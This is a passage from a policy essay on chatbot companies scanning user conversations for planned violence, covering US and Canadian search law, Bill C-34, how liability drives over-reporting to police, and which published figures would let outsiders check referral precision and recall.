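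The Supreme Court took this approach in *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), a case about private railways testing workers for drugs and alcohol. Federal rules required some tests and authorised others. The Court held that the Fourth Amendment applied to both kinds, but upheld them as reasonable for the sake of safety. A court could uphold compulsory scanning on the same ground, though reading a billion people's private conversations is a much bigger intrusion than testing train crews.

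US law on child abuse material avoids the problem by requiring companies to report what they find without requiring them to look for it. Park (2025) treats this distinction, "mandatory reporting, not mandatory searching", as central to why the system complies with the Fourth Amendment.

If Congress ordered chatbot companies to scan for planned violence, a defendant could argue that the state had searched his conversations without a warrant or any reason to suspect him. He would also have to show that he could reasonably expect those conversations to be private. Perkins Coie, a law firm, calls that an open question, though speakers at a panel it describes argued that police should generally need a warrant for stored chats. The Supreme Court's ruling in *Chatrie* supports their argument. According to Best Lawyers, the Court held 6–3 that obtaining a suspect's location data was a search.

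If the defendant won, the court might exclude the conversation and whatever the police found because of it. The police could still have prevented the attack, but prosecutors might be unable to convict the man who planned it.

A law that made companies liable for missed attacks without ordering them to search would be harder to classify, because a company might see searching as the only way to avoid liability.

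Canada has a similar protection in section 8 of its Charter of Rights and Freedoms. Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026) explains that a law authorising a search must be reasonable and intrude on privacy no more than reasonably necessary. Under section 12 of the bill, companies would not have to search proactively for harmful content.

The Epoch Times opinion article *Bill C-34’s AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk* argues that section 51 would force companies to monitor everything anyway, because software can't interrupt dangerous conversations without examining all the others. Section 12 may not help, since its definition of harmful content covers threats and incitement but does not clearly cover a private confession of intent. The article's argument is correct but incomplete. A chatbot already processes every message to answer it, and it could interrupt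 a conversation without creating a flag or showing anything to an employee. The privacy risk depends mostly on whether the company records the interruption and how it uses that record.

In a submission on a separate Canadian bill about police access to data, Citizen Lab and CCLA (2026) argue that a company's willingness to hand over information cannot replace the consent of the person the information is about. If Canadian courts applied that view to chatbots, police might need a further legal basis to use what a company volunteers, at least outside an emergency.

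### Why liability leads to over-reporting

A company bears little of the harm when it refers a harmless user, so its threshold for referral can be far below society's. If a missed planner costs the company M on average and a referral costs it k in staff time, the company saves money by referring anyone whose chance of being a planner is above k / M. Suppose a referral costs $500 and a missed planner costs $1 million on average, after allowing for the many planners who never attack and the many victims who never sue. The company's threshold is then 0.05%. Its software has a precision of 0.09%, so it would save money by referring all of the roughly one million people flagged, without reviewing any of them. Society's threshold, on the illustrative values, is 9.1%, about 180 times higher.

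In practice, bad publicity would deter a company from making a large number of wrong referrals to the police. Users would leave, and police forces would complain or stop reading the referrals. These pressures are weaker when the number of wrong referrals is moderate.

Banks already over-report somewhat. American financial institutions filed about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in the 2023 fiscal year. In a 2011 model he called a theory of "crying wolf", the economist Előd Takáts showed that high fines for failing to report can lead banks to report so many transactions that investigators learn less from the reports. His model implies that smaller fines would help, as possibly would charging banks a fee for each report. Police officers have a similar problem sorting through reports of child abuse material.

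Giansante argues the opposite, that companies will tend towards inaction if they set their own thresholds and face no consequences for mistakes. That may well describe June 2025, when OpenAI's leaders had little to lose by keeping quiet. It fits late 2026 less well, because OpenAI now faces lawsuits from victims' families and a province, and it makes more than two referrals a day. Both arguments can be right, because a company responds to whichever mistake would harm it more.

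Legislators could make the legal consequences of missing an attack and of wrongly reporting a user more equal for companies. They could protect a company from liability for a missed attack if a trained reviewer had applied published criteria and recorded the reasons for dismissing the case. They could also require companies to compensate users they report carelessly. A company's liability would then depend on its process, and the company would have a reason to keep the evidence that auditors need.

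Under that protection, a company could faithfully follow a bad process and escape responsibility for an obvious miss. The protection would work only if somebody outside the company checked whether the process finds dangerous people.

### What outsiders need to check performance

Current disclosures don't allow such a check. OpenAI lists 794 government requests between January and June 2026, of which 620 were for account information, 146 were for content, and 28 were emergency requests. At its third-quarter pace, the company would make about half as many referrals on its own initiative in six months, but the page that lists the government requests doesn't give a count of these referrals.

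The US government may hold another count. The U.S. Code (2010) requires the attorney general to report to Congress each year on the number of accounts from which the Justice Department received voluntary emergency disclosures. The FBI is part of that department, so referrals like Darren Zhou's should appear in the total if the Act covers chatbots. But the figure would combine disclosures from AI companies with those from email and phone providers, and leave out referrals that go straight to local police.

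Bill C-34 would provide more information. Chatbot companies would have to give the Commission a digital safety plan with any criteria they use for police referrals, the number of referrals, the agencies they notified and the circumstances. The public version would have to leave out the circumstances. Companies would also have to report how many flags users submit about the chatbot, but not how many users their own software flags or what the police found after a referral. The government could add these requirements by regulation. Without them, the Commission would know how many people a company reported but could not work out how often the company was right.

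A fuller set of figures would let outsiders estimate most of what matters:

| What the company publishes | What outsiders could estimate |
|---|---|
| Users flagged, by type of harm and by language | Workload, and an upper limit on the false positive rate |
| Flags reviewed, dismissed and waiting | How selective reviewers are, and how many cases they never reach |
| Bans and referrals, by type | Which targets the company acts on |
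| Outcome of each referral, including unknown outcomes | A range for precision |
| Appeals, and how many succeed | A minimum number of wrongful bans |
| Results of random audits of unflagged conversations | Recall for the more common targets |
| A confidence interval for every estimated rate | Whether a change is larger than chance |

Unknown outcomes can matter more than sampling error. If police report back on 120 of 200 referrals and find that 30 of those people had made preparations for an attack, the company might announce a precision of 25%. But precision among all 200 is 15% if none of the other 80 had made preparations and 55% if all of them had. The company should publish that range, especially since police may be more likely to reply about cases that ended in an arrest.

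Appeals can help identify false positives only among bans. A user can't appeal a police referral he doesn't know about, and an appeal couldn't undo a police visit anyway. Even for bans, a low number of successful appeals is weak evidence that the decisions were right, because some wrongly banned users will open an account with a competitor instead of appealing.

A random audit could estimate recall for users in a violent crisis. Suppose software flags 200,000 users in a week and reviewers confirm that 60,000 of them are in such a crisis. Independent auditors then read the conversations of 50,000 randomly chosen users from the 1.2 billion whom the software did not flag, and find ten more. That suggests the software missed about 240,000 people, which would make its recall 20%. With only ten cases in the sample, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 12% to 34%. Auditing four times as many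 users would roughly halve the width of that interval.

Such an audit would itself harm privacy, because auditors would read the conversations of 50,000 people who gave no cause for concern. Auditors could reduce the harm by removing names, asking for volunteers or letting a language model pick out the few conversations that need a human reader. But volunteers probably differ from other users, and a model similar to the company's own software may miss the same cases. Auditors could test for such misses by having people read a small random share of the conversations the model did not pick out.
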